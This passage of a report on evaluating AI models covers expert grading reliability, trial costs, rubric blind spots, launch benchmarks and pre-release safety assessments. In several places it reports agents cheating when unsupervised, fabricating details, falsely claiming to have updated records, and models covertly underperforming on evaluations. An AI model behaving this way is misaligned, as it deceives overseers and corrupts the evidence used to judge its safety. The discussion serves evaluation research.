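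Progress since then may have been faster. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Sai, an agent made by Simular, scored 73% in August on a test of multi-step computer tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. The copy-and-paste failures Ho saw are probably out of date. The broader conclusion has held up better, since none of the newer models in Epoch AI's later test on its own work met the standard for an employee.

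Ho doesn't expect to lose the job as soon as agents can do all three tasks. When a model takes over one part of a job, people spend more time on the parts that remain. For example, Epoch's staff prepare podcast questions in advance. If a model did that better, the difficult part would be following up on a guest's answers during the recording. People often notice such requirements only when something goes wrong, so the requirements are hard to list beforehand, which is a good argument for long trials.

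This was a small test in which Ho chose the tasks, knew which work came from a model and was the only judge. Ho also used the agents as a busy colleague would and thinks others could get more out of them. Managers who assess people on probation have similar biases, but they watch for months and have usually supervised other people in the same job.

### What one trial can't establish

Kapoor and colleagues list most of the weaknesses of open-world evaluation themselves, including that every group runs its trial differently. People disagreed sharply about the C compiler that Anthropic's agents built, partly because nobody had said clearly what the experiment was meant to measure. The compiler could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, which was impressive evidence that agents can work for a long time on a well-defined task. But users complained that it needed extra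 setup to compile "hello world", the first program that beginners write, so it was much weaker evidence that agents can build software people can rely on. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by stating beforehand which conclusion a success would support.

Comparing models is harder because it takes many runs. To distinguish an agent that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, evaluators would need about 39 attempts by each (for the usual 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At $1,000 an attempt, running the app experiment 78 times would cost about $78,000 and send 78 test apps to Apple's reviewers. For a project as expensive as the compiler, the cost would exceed $1.5 million. A company choosing between two good models will rarely learn from trials like these which is better.

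Human help also makes it hard to tell what the agent itself achieved. In one experiment, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and found ways to cheat when left alone, but one succeeded with guidance from people. Help can also be less visible. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Claude to rebuild a popular web framework for about $1,100, but the project relied heavily on existing tests and other people's software. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. Those records wouldn't settle every case, and they admit that blaming a crash during the app experiment on the scaffold rather than the agent was a judgement call.

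The environment also changes. Apple can alter its forms, and the internet gains guides and examples that later agents can look up. An agent that publishes an app next year may be more capable, or it may have found a description of the first experiment. Releasing the full logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did, is good practice because it lets others check their conclusions, but it also makes the task easier for later agents.

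Even with the logs, checking takes a long time. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for following long agent runs, examined one of the shadow evaluations and found that it had generated 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from helper agents. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them all. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the evaluations spent over a hundred hours on the logs. That is far more attention than most employees' work receives, but the parts nobody read could still contain another fabrication like the invented phone number.

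Some benchmark developers are trying to get part of the realism without these drawbacks. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks in which agents get short requests and have to work with emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents running on the leading models failed to complete about four tasks in ten. Because every agent gets the same tasks, the results are much easier to compare than those of two shops. Saved files can reproduce an untidy office fairly well, but not events such as ten days without a reply from Apple or customers pushing hard for a bargain.

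### Judging people and models together

The difficulty of separating human and machine contributions matters less to a company whose staff will work with the model anyway, because it needs to know how well staff and model perform together. Some researchers argue that evaluators should measure this directly instead of comparing models against people. They worry that testing models alone pushes developers towards replacing workers and gives them little reason to build models that ask good questions or help people learn.

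Bansal and colleagues showed that people working with a more accurate model can get worse results if its mistakes are harder to predict. Suppose an office has 100 invoices to process, 20 of them handwritten. One model gets 90 right, with errors scattered at random, so the staff don't know which invoices to check. Another gets only 85 right, but all its errors are on handwritten invoices. If the staff process the 20 handwritten ones themselves and get 19 right, the office ends up with 99 correct invoices, compared with 90 using the stronger model.

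Results with real teams vary. Woelfle and colleagues (2024) found that people and models together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either did alone. Chen and Chan (2024) found that the way people use the model matters. Non-experts produced work closer to an expert's standard when a model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the drafts, because they stuck too closely to its text.

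Schmutz and colleagues (2024) found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust, and that trust tended to fall over time because people had expected too much at the start. This is part of the case for watching a team over months, since a one-day trial would measure the team while expectations were still high. It would also miss slower effects, such as staff losing a skill they no longer practise or learning which of the model's answers to check.

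A software company could run such a trial by dividing real programming problems between four arrangements: people alone, the model alone, people working with the model, and people reviewing its work afterwards. It could record the problems solved, the hours spent, and how often staff accepted a bad suggestion or rejected a good one. It could also give staff one set of problems to solve without help before the trial and another after it, to see whether they were gaining or losing skills.

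Such a trial needs many participants, because people differ in skill and in how well they use AI. It would also be the wrong test for an agent that works unattended overnight. And a company that spends months on it may finish with results for an outdated model. Ho tested Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The company could still use its record of how staff perform without AI, and try the new model on similar problems in a shorter trial. It would have to check again how much staff trust the model, since people who have learned where one model fails may check the wrong parts of the next model's work.

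## How reliable and how expensive is expert judgement of models?

Every expert-style assessment, from a blind comparison to a trial lasting months, depends on someone's judgement. Experts disagree, charge for their time, and sometimes respond to things other than quality. Researchers have measured most of these problems, and many have at least a partial remedy.

### How often do experts agree?

In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models' work with professionals' work, a grader's verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model, 0.5 if it is a tie and 0 if it favours the professional. If two graders give the same piece of work H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

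A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Patwardhan and colleagues found an average agreement of 70.8% between human graders, and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5. They scored each pair of verdicts 1 if they were identical, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if one grader called a tie and the other had a preference.

Two graders who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so 70.8% agreement is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement in this way.

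The usual remedy for unreliable grading is to add graders. If every comparison has a right answer and each grader independently finds it with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 70.8% then implies that q is about 82%, and a majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. But a majority vote won't correct an error that all three share, such as being too easily impressed by attractive slides.

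Doctors disagree about as much. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health questions, includes physician-written criteria for judging the answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of their verdicts were passes, two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

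Selecting graders more carefully would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing clearer questions should therefore help, but only modestly, because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation.

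Judges agree more easily when the criteria are specific. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each completed the same ten scenarios with doctors and two AI systems. On a checklist written for each case, their rankings nearly matched (0.915, where 1 is a perfect match). Reliability was poor on whether the doctor explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns. These are among the qualities that people most want human judges to assess, because an answer key can't measure them.

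Averaging also helps, though it may take many people. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the average score of five clinicians had a reliability of 0.49 out of 1. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k raters, each with reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.49 with five raters implies about 0.16 for one clinician, and it would take about 21 clinicians to reach 0.8.

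Those figures concern scores for single answers. Rankings of models are much steadier because they average over many answers. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on model-generated research ideas. Rankings recalculated with half of the judges had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, two model judges gave the same overall label to only 51.6% of answers but still ranked the models in nearly the same order. A panel can therefore be good enough to choose between models even if its verdict on any one answer is doubtful. A hospital that wants experts to decide whether a particular answer is safe needs much higher agreement on single answers.

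### How many judgements does a conclusion need?

The two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues both ended in rejection. If an agent's true chance of acceptance is p, the probability of two rejections is (1 − p)². The highest plausible value of p, at the one-sided 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Two rejections are therefore compatible with an agent that succeeds up to 78% of the time. After n rejections in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls to 26% after ten rejections and below 10% after 29. The reviewers' comments are better evidence than the number of rejections, because they show that both papers were far below the standard and failed in similar ways.

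Blind comparisons are easier to collect in large numbers, but a small preference takes a lot of them to detect. Suppose experts would prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. To distinguish this from an even split, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester needs

n = [1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The table applies the same formula to other preferences. It uses the average time a GDPval grader took to review a task for the first time, 109 minutes, and the cost of that time at median wages, $86.

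| True preference for A | Comparisons needed | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 85 | $4,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 352 | $16,700 |
| 54% | 1,225 | 2,225 | $105,000 |

The difference in the last row is roughly equal to Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Claude Opus 5 on the automated version of GDPval. A company would rarely pay $105,000 to confirm such a small difference, and it probably wouldn't need to, since the two models would serve it about equally well.

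The formula assumes the comparisons are independent. GDPval makes nine comparisons per task, and a model that misunderstands a task tends to lose all nine. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model give about as much information as 580 independent ones (1,980 divided by 1 + 8 × 0.3). Testers with a fixed budget therefore usually learn more from new tasks than from extra graders on the old ones.

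### Can experts keep up with new models?

The 1,980 comparisons for one model, at 109 minutes each, take about 3,600 hours and cost roughly $170,000. Graders may need less time than that, because they can review a task faster once they have seen it. The $170,000 may be too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with more experience than the median wage reflects.

A hundred graders could do this work in about a week. Finding them takes longer, since OpenAI accepted only about a tenth of applicants and then had to train them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in October, with three versions in between, or about one every two months. An existing panel can keep up with that pace, but a company probably can't recruit a new panel for each model fast enough.

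Even with willing experts, slower methods fall behind new model releases. Kirgis and colleagues report that in-depth grading takes days per paper, and newer models were already out when they published their results in August 2026. The results are still useful as a record of how agents fail, because that is likely to change more slowly than their scores.

Testers can cut the cost by stopping early when one model is clearly ahead, provided they set the stopping rule in advance. They can also have a cheap automated grader eliminate weak models and use experts only to judge the last two or three.

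### Lessons from public voting

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has collected far more blind comparisons than any expert panel. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". The voters aren't selected for expertise, but many of the biases that affect their votes can also affect expert panels.

Judges' standards rise over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters also became stricter, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's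 share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

An expert panel that accepts 20% of one model's work this year and 20% of its successor's work next year may therefore have missed a real improvement. The panel can correct for this by including some unchanged work in every round and measuring how the marks for that work drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The old human patches in METR's code review served a similar purpose, and maintainers may have rejected some of them because standards had risen since the projects merged them.

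Style also affects votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government supports, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the properties most consistently linked to votes. This doesn't prove bias, because an answer with bold text may also be better organised. A tester could check whether format itself matters by giving graders the same content in two formats. If graders prefer one, the tester can decide whether that preference is reasonable, as it might be for a slide deck but not for a diagnosis.

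Developers can also exploit chance. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If a company tested ten equally good variants, each in 194 comparisons against a rival of the same quality, the luckiest would be expected to win about 55.5% of its comparisons. Their study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), adds that the site told companies when testing began and which alias their model had, which could make it easier to manipulate votes. Expert panels can avoid the first problem by publishing every result, or by testing the chosen variant again with new graders.

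### Recognition and interest

Graders may recognise AI work even without labels, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge about GDPval. Asking graders to guess which version a model made shows how often this happens, but not whether it affects their marks. Even if recognised work gets lower marks, this may be because bad AI work is easier to recognise, rather than because graders are prejudiced. A better test would randomly label the same pieces of work "human" or "AI" and see whether the label changes the marks.

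Graders can also have a stake in the result. OpenAI paid the GDPval graders, but their pay did not depend on how the models did, and none of the paper's authors graded any work. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI still chose the tasks and decided when to publish. Reviewers of shadow evaluations have a stake in their own answer to the question. In both cases, a second panel with no connection to the developer or the original research could regrade a sample. This would cost little compared with the first round and would show whether the graders' stake had affected their grades.

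### Work that the judge can't check

An expert who marks a model against their own answers can't recognise when the model is better than they are. Suppose the expert diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and the model 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would score about 76%, the share of cases both get right, plus up to 1 percentage point for cases in which both make the same mistake. A model that copied all the expert's answers would score 100%, although it would be right in only 80% of cases.

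Model judges have a similar weakness because they can mistake unfamiliar evidence for false evidence. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, told a model judge to look for invented medical evidence. It caught 90.6% of the fabrications but often rejected real studies, particularly ones published after its training data ended. A human specialist who has fallen behind on the literature could make the same mistake.

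Expertise is also less reliable in some fields than in others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition is trustworthy only if their field has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. Engineers soon learn whether code they approved breaks, while someone who approves a 20-year political forecast gets almost no feedback. Philip Tetlock found that experts do poorly at such forecasts.

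In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built on Chinese online consultations, physicians with ample time and reference materials gave better answers than those working under ordinary conditions. Graders would probably also benefit from more time and better references, but these are not enough for work beyond any grader's ability. Testers then have to find something easier to check, such as a formal proof, a measurement or the eventual outcome for a patient.

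Testers can also check how reliable the experts are. They can plant known errors in good work, mix it with unaltered work, and count how many errors each expert finds and how many false alarms each raises. An expert who misses half of the planted errors will probably miss many of the model's own errors too. A panel's verdict means little without some measure of how often its experts make such mistakes.

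### Models that don't do their best

Examiners can usually assume that human candidates are trying, because they want to pass, but this is less safe to assume of models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. If a model holds back in this way, experts may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. They may also judge a model too favourably if it recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

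Benchmarks have the same problem, but experts who read the logs have a better chance of noticing it. For instance, they may see an agent abandon a working solution, where a benchmark would only record a failure. Testers can also repeat a task with a different stated purpose, or hide test tasks among ordinary ones, and compare the results.

Some misconduct can be detected without an expert. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) ran repeated tests in finance, healthcare and programming and found agents that reported updating a record when they had never used the necessary tool. A grader who reads only the final answer would probably believe the agent, but a program can detect the false report by comparing it with the log. Although Bousetouane's company makes the testing software, anyone with the logs can check a finding of this kind.

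### What HealthBench's rubrics miss

Like JobBench, HealthBench uses a model to grade responses against expert-written rubrics. HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, and *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria over 11 months.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, when applying the criteria, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with an F1 score of 0.709. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 graded answers and got nearly the same score, 0.707.

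But consistent marking doesn't guarantee that a rubric catches dangerous mistakes. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, planted one medical error in each, and marked both versions against the same rubric. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the errors serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common outcome was that both versions got the same score. In one example, raising a dose a hundredfold made no noticeable difference to the score.

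The summary score is how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect rubric would give 1. HealthBench reached 0.599, and its successor, HealthBench Professional, was close to chance. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, so fewer of them are likely to check the altered fact.

Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors rubrics missed most often, although clinicians agreed that these errors mattered. A physician who writes a rubric can require the right drug but can't list every wrong dose a model might give. Checking each claim against web sources caught many of the missed errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

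The errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a high HealthBench score as evidence that a model's medical advice is safe.

### JADE and distilled expert judgement

JADE, which researchers at Alibaba developed, tries to catch errors that no rubric anticipated. They tested it on reports that answer business questions, such as whether there is a market for customised cashmere coats. It works in five steps:

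1. Experts write general standards for the field once. For this test they wrote 17, covering matters such as comparing prices and finding suppliers, in less than 15 working days in total.
2. The system selects the standards that apply to a question, and a model turns them into a checklist of yes-or-no items.
3. A model reads the report and lists its main factual claims and the reasoning that depends on them.
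4. A second model checks the facts on the web, and a judge marks the remaining items. Any conclusion that relies on a false fact gets zero.
5. The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the evidence score, so a report needs both.

One report recommended selling a coral pink coat because coral pink was Pantone's colour of the year for 2026. Pantone's choice was actually Cloud Dancer, a white, so the recommendation scored zero. An expert with no interest in colour trends might have praised the idea. The system can also be too strict about small errors. It failed a currency conversion for being off by about 1.5%, which few people planning a coat business would care about.

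Lin and colleagues had five experts mark 180 reports. Scores from JADE, a model judge with extra structure, had a correlation of 0.858 with the experts' average, compared with 0.667 for a model judge without that structure. Pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.831 with each other, but this isn't directly comparable with JADE's figure, because an average is less noisy than one person's marks and therefore easier to match. If the experts were equally reliable, one of them would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the average of three others. By that standard, JADE agrees with the experts almost as well as another expert would, and it is far cheaper, at about 13 cents per report.

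JADE did much worse in medicine, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.228 with those from HealthBench's own rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.530 after the researchers excluded the 20% of cases that fitted worst, which tended to have criteria with specific details such as exact doses. Those details can decide whether a patient is harmed, so 0.228 is the better guide to how it would do in a clinic.

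Goldfarb and colleagues start by interviewing senior experts, who look at real AI answers and explain how they judge them. A small team turns the explanations into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of examples, and engineers adjust a model judge until it reproduces those labels. They then test the judge on examples it hasn't seen.

Their first subject was news. The table shows how well two experts agreed on the test examples and how well the judge matched the final expert labels. Alpha and F1 are different measures, so the two columns can't show whether the judge was better than an expert.

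| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The researchers asked two AI agents to write their own rubrics for source quality without expert labels. The agents were much worse than the trained judge at identifying bad sources. Their chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the trained judge. The trained judge had an advantage, because engineers had tuned it on expert labels, while the agents invented their own scales and revised them once. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that builds these judges.

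The results are encouraging for narrow decisions, such as whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank. They are weaker for the overall quality of an answer's sources, where the judge's correlation with the experts was only 0.37. The company had not yet validated a judge for factual accuracy, the quality news readers would probably care about most.

### Is a fixed judge a benchmark again?

HealthBench is a benchmark even though physicians wrote its criteria, because its questions, criteria and grader are all fixed. JADE's checklist changes with each report, but the procedure that produces it and the 150 test questions stay the same. Goldfarb and colleagues don't publish their questions, and they plan to keep about 65% of them fixed and replace the rest over time. This reduces the risk of contamination, but most of the test is still a benchmark.

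A fixed judge doesn't become stricter over the years, and it lets testers compare a new model with an old one for a few dollars. But developers can train models to score well with it. Farrow and colleagues note that rubric scores now also serve as rewards in training, so training doesn't penalize errors that the rubric misses. They cite a study in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

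A judge can also become outdated even if its instructions stay the same. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites evidence that judges trained on a narrow marking scheme often do badly outside it, and new models produce kinds of work that the original examples didn't include. For example, the Center for AI Safety's judge for freelance projects was far too lenient with newer models. A judge may also favour its own developer's models. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with human experts when it marked work by capable OpenAI models.

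Experts therefore have to regrade a sample for each new generation of models, without seeing the judge's marks. At GDPval's rates, 100 comparisons would take about 180 hours and cost $8,600. That is enough to estimate the judge's agreement with experts to within about nine percentage points. A check this precise would have exposed the error in the freelance judge, but it could miss a smaller bias towards one company's models.

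## How far has evaluation moved from benchmarks to expert judgement?

Developers still rely mainly on benchmarks when they present a new model. The headline figures in three recent launches by OpenAI and Anthropic came from 21 different evaluations, only one of which clearly relies on human experts to grade the work. The shift towards expert judgement has gone further in decisions about whether a model is safe to release, mainly because models now pass many of the tests that were once enough to decide this.

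### Who grades the headline evaluations?

The three launches are GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The count leaves out Gemini 4, even though Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has a card for one version of it, so the result may not hold for Google.

The evaluations are the five that OpenAI charts first in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 14 in the comparison table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the six in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's announcement. Three rules decide where each one goes:

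1. The grader is the person or program that decides whether the finished work is good. Experts who only wrote the questions or the rubric are not graders.
2. An evaluation that produces two kinds of score counts once.
3. Developers seldom name the grader at launch, so an evaluation counts as "unclear" unless its usual design settles the matter.

| Launch | Program | Model judge | Human experts | Unclear | Total |
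|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| All three, without repeats | 5 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 21 |

Programs grade Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, ARC-AGI-3, the hardest tier of FrontierMath and a robotics simulation. On Humanity's Last Exam, an AI model compares each answer with a key. Of these evaluations, only the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects, uses human graders.

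The count is rough because 14 cases are unclear, but it probably misses few human graders. The unclear cases include rediscovering known software flaws, operating a computer and reading charts, all of which software can easily check. A developer that paid experts to grade its model's work would also have good reason to advertise it.

The human-graded Remote Labor Index was also informative. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October, had managed 51 projects. That gap of 20 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce with so many projects.

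OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, from expert judgement towards benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) noted the model's strong results on GDPval, a benchmark of complicated professional tasks. Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* reports that judges rated the model's work at least as good as a specialist's in 70.9% of comparisons. Nine months later, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that GDPval was missing from the launch. OpenAI published 42 rows of scores for GPT-6 Astra, none of them labelled as human-graded. It may have dropped GDPval because scores were already high, or because human grading is hard to fit into a launch schedule.

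Expert opinion does appear on launch pages in other forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with finished projects, including three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. OpenAI quotes customers such as the legal AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. These examples resemble a job applicant's portfolio and references, which employers know the applicant picked. A formal proof is convincing no matter who picked it, because a computer can check it, but a customer's praise is much weaker evidence because the company chose which customers to quote.

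Some of the benchmarks, meanwhile, have lost part of the comparability that is their main advantage over expert judgement. Anthropic warns that each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity evaluation, come from different tasks. A reader therefore can't use them to rank the models, even though they share a row in the table. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, where the results for Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks that involved a fallback model. (Anthropic's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.)

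### Evidence that a model can't do something

Customers want to know what a model can do, but safety decisions often depend on whether it lacks a particular ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A developer needs evidence that a model falls short of a given level to release it without the safeguards for that level.

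A benchmark can provide evidence of safety if it tests a skill that the dangerous task requires. Suppose designing a new weapon requires the ability to plan a certain kind of laboratory experiment. A model that can't plan the experiment can't design the weapon, but one that can may still lack other necessary skills. Once models saturate such tests, developers lose their evidence of safety but still don't know whether the models are dangerous. METR's time horizons have the same problem.

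OpenAI has often responded with harder benchmarks. In its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it dropped two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent) because recent models had saturated them. For several other risks, it now uses difficult conversations based on real use because an older set had become too easy. These are still benchmarks, and Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the tests that OpenAI kept.

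OpenAI used both benchmarks and expert judgement to assess Astra's cybersecurity abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. Experts also assessed Astra without its usual safeguards and found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers.

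If experts get a model to produce an attack even once, they prove that it has the ability, but if they fail, they may not have tried the right approach. Expert testing is therefore better at establishing danger than at ruling it out. Ruling it out is even harder if a model can underperform undetected, as Astra could when OpenAI pushed it to do so on evaluations.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then needed evidence that its safeguards worked, rather than evidence that the model lacked the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. As developers acknowledge that their models have more of these capabilities, the important tests are increasingly about whether anyone can get past the safeguards.

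### Anthropic's survey of 16 researchers

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of risk, called ASL-4, in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher. They said no, and Anthropic relied on that answer to keep the model below ASL-4. Anthropic later said that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had also reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests.

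These researchers were well placed to answer because they knew what a junior colleague does and could use the model on the same work. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, so many outsiders would reasonably discount their opinion. They could also be biased the other way, since researchers may be reluctant to believe that a model could do a job like theirs.

The small sample is a lesser problem. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all had said no, up to 17% of all the researchers could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). A larger survey would reduce this margin but not a bias shared by the whole staff. Anthropic could learn more by giving the model a junior researcher's real assignments for several weeks and having people review the results without knowing who produced them. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's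 work came close to this.

Assessing later models has still required judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

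*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the next system card and calls such decisions "a function of vibes". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well.

The same review quotes an exercise that is much closer to a professional assessment than the staff survey was. Teams had 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on one of two scientific scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders then scored their reports:

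- No report so far, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 said that they could not have finished in time without it.
- The model often cited research that was only loosely relevant, and it exaggerated how new its ideas were.

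The graders estimated that the model made the work more than seven times as fast, assuming an eight-hour working day. The participants were also guessing what they could have done alone. The low marks for feasibility are better evidence, because the graders could read the reports they were marking.

Mowshowitz agrees that the results did not justify a higher biological risk level but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have. Professional examiners usually set the pass mark, or a method for setting it, before they see the candidate's answers. Without either, a company can watch the scores rise a little with each model and never have to act. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least separates the evaluations used to assess a threshold from others reported for information, so readers can see which results bore on the decision.

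### Outside assessors, forecasts and controlled studies

Using independent assessors is the most direct way to answer the objection about staff opinion, and developers already do this. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed with the company's own view that the model remained well below human researchers and engineers. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra included alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute also assessed how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning.

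According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the group got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

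The most important finding was that an early version of the model, for which OpenAI had switched off the separate filters for biological content, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway, but the early version would have had no backup if the filters failed.

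This is good evidence that outside assessment can change a model before release. However, much of SecureBio's assessment consisted of benchmarks. Using outside testers makes an assessment more independent of the developer, but not necessarily more like the assessment of a human expert. The developer also still controls access. SecureBio had 18 days between getting the model and delivering its final report, which is enough time to run many benchmarks but not to watch people use the model over several months.

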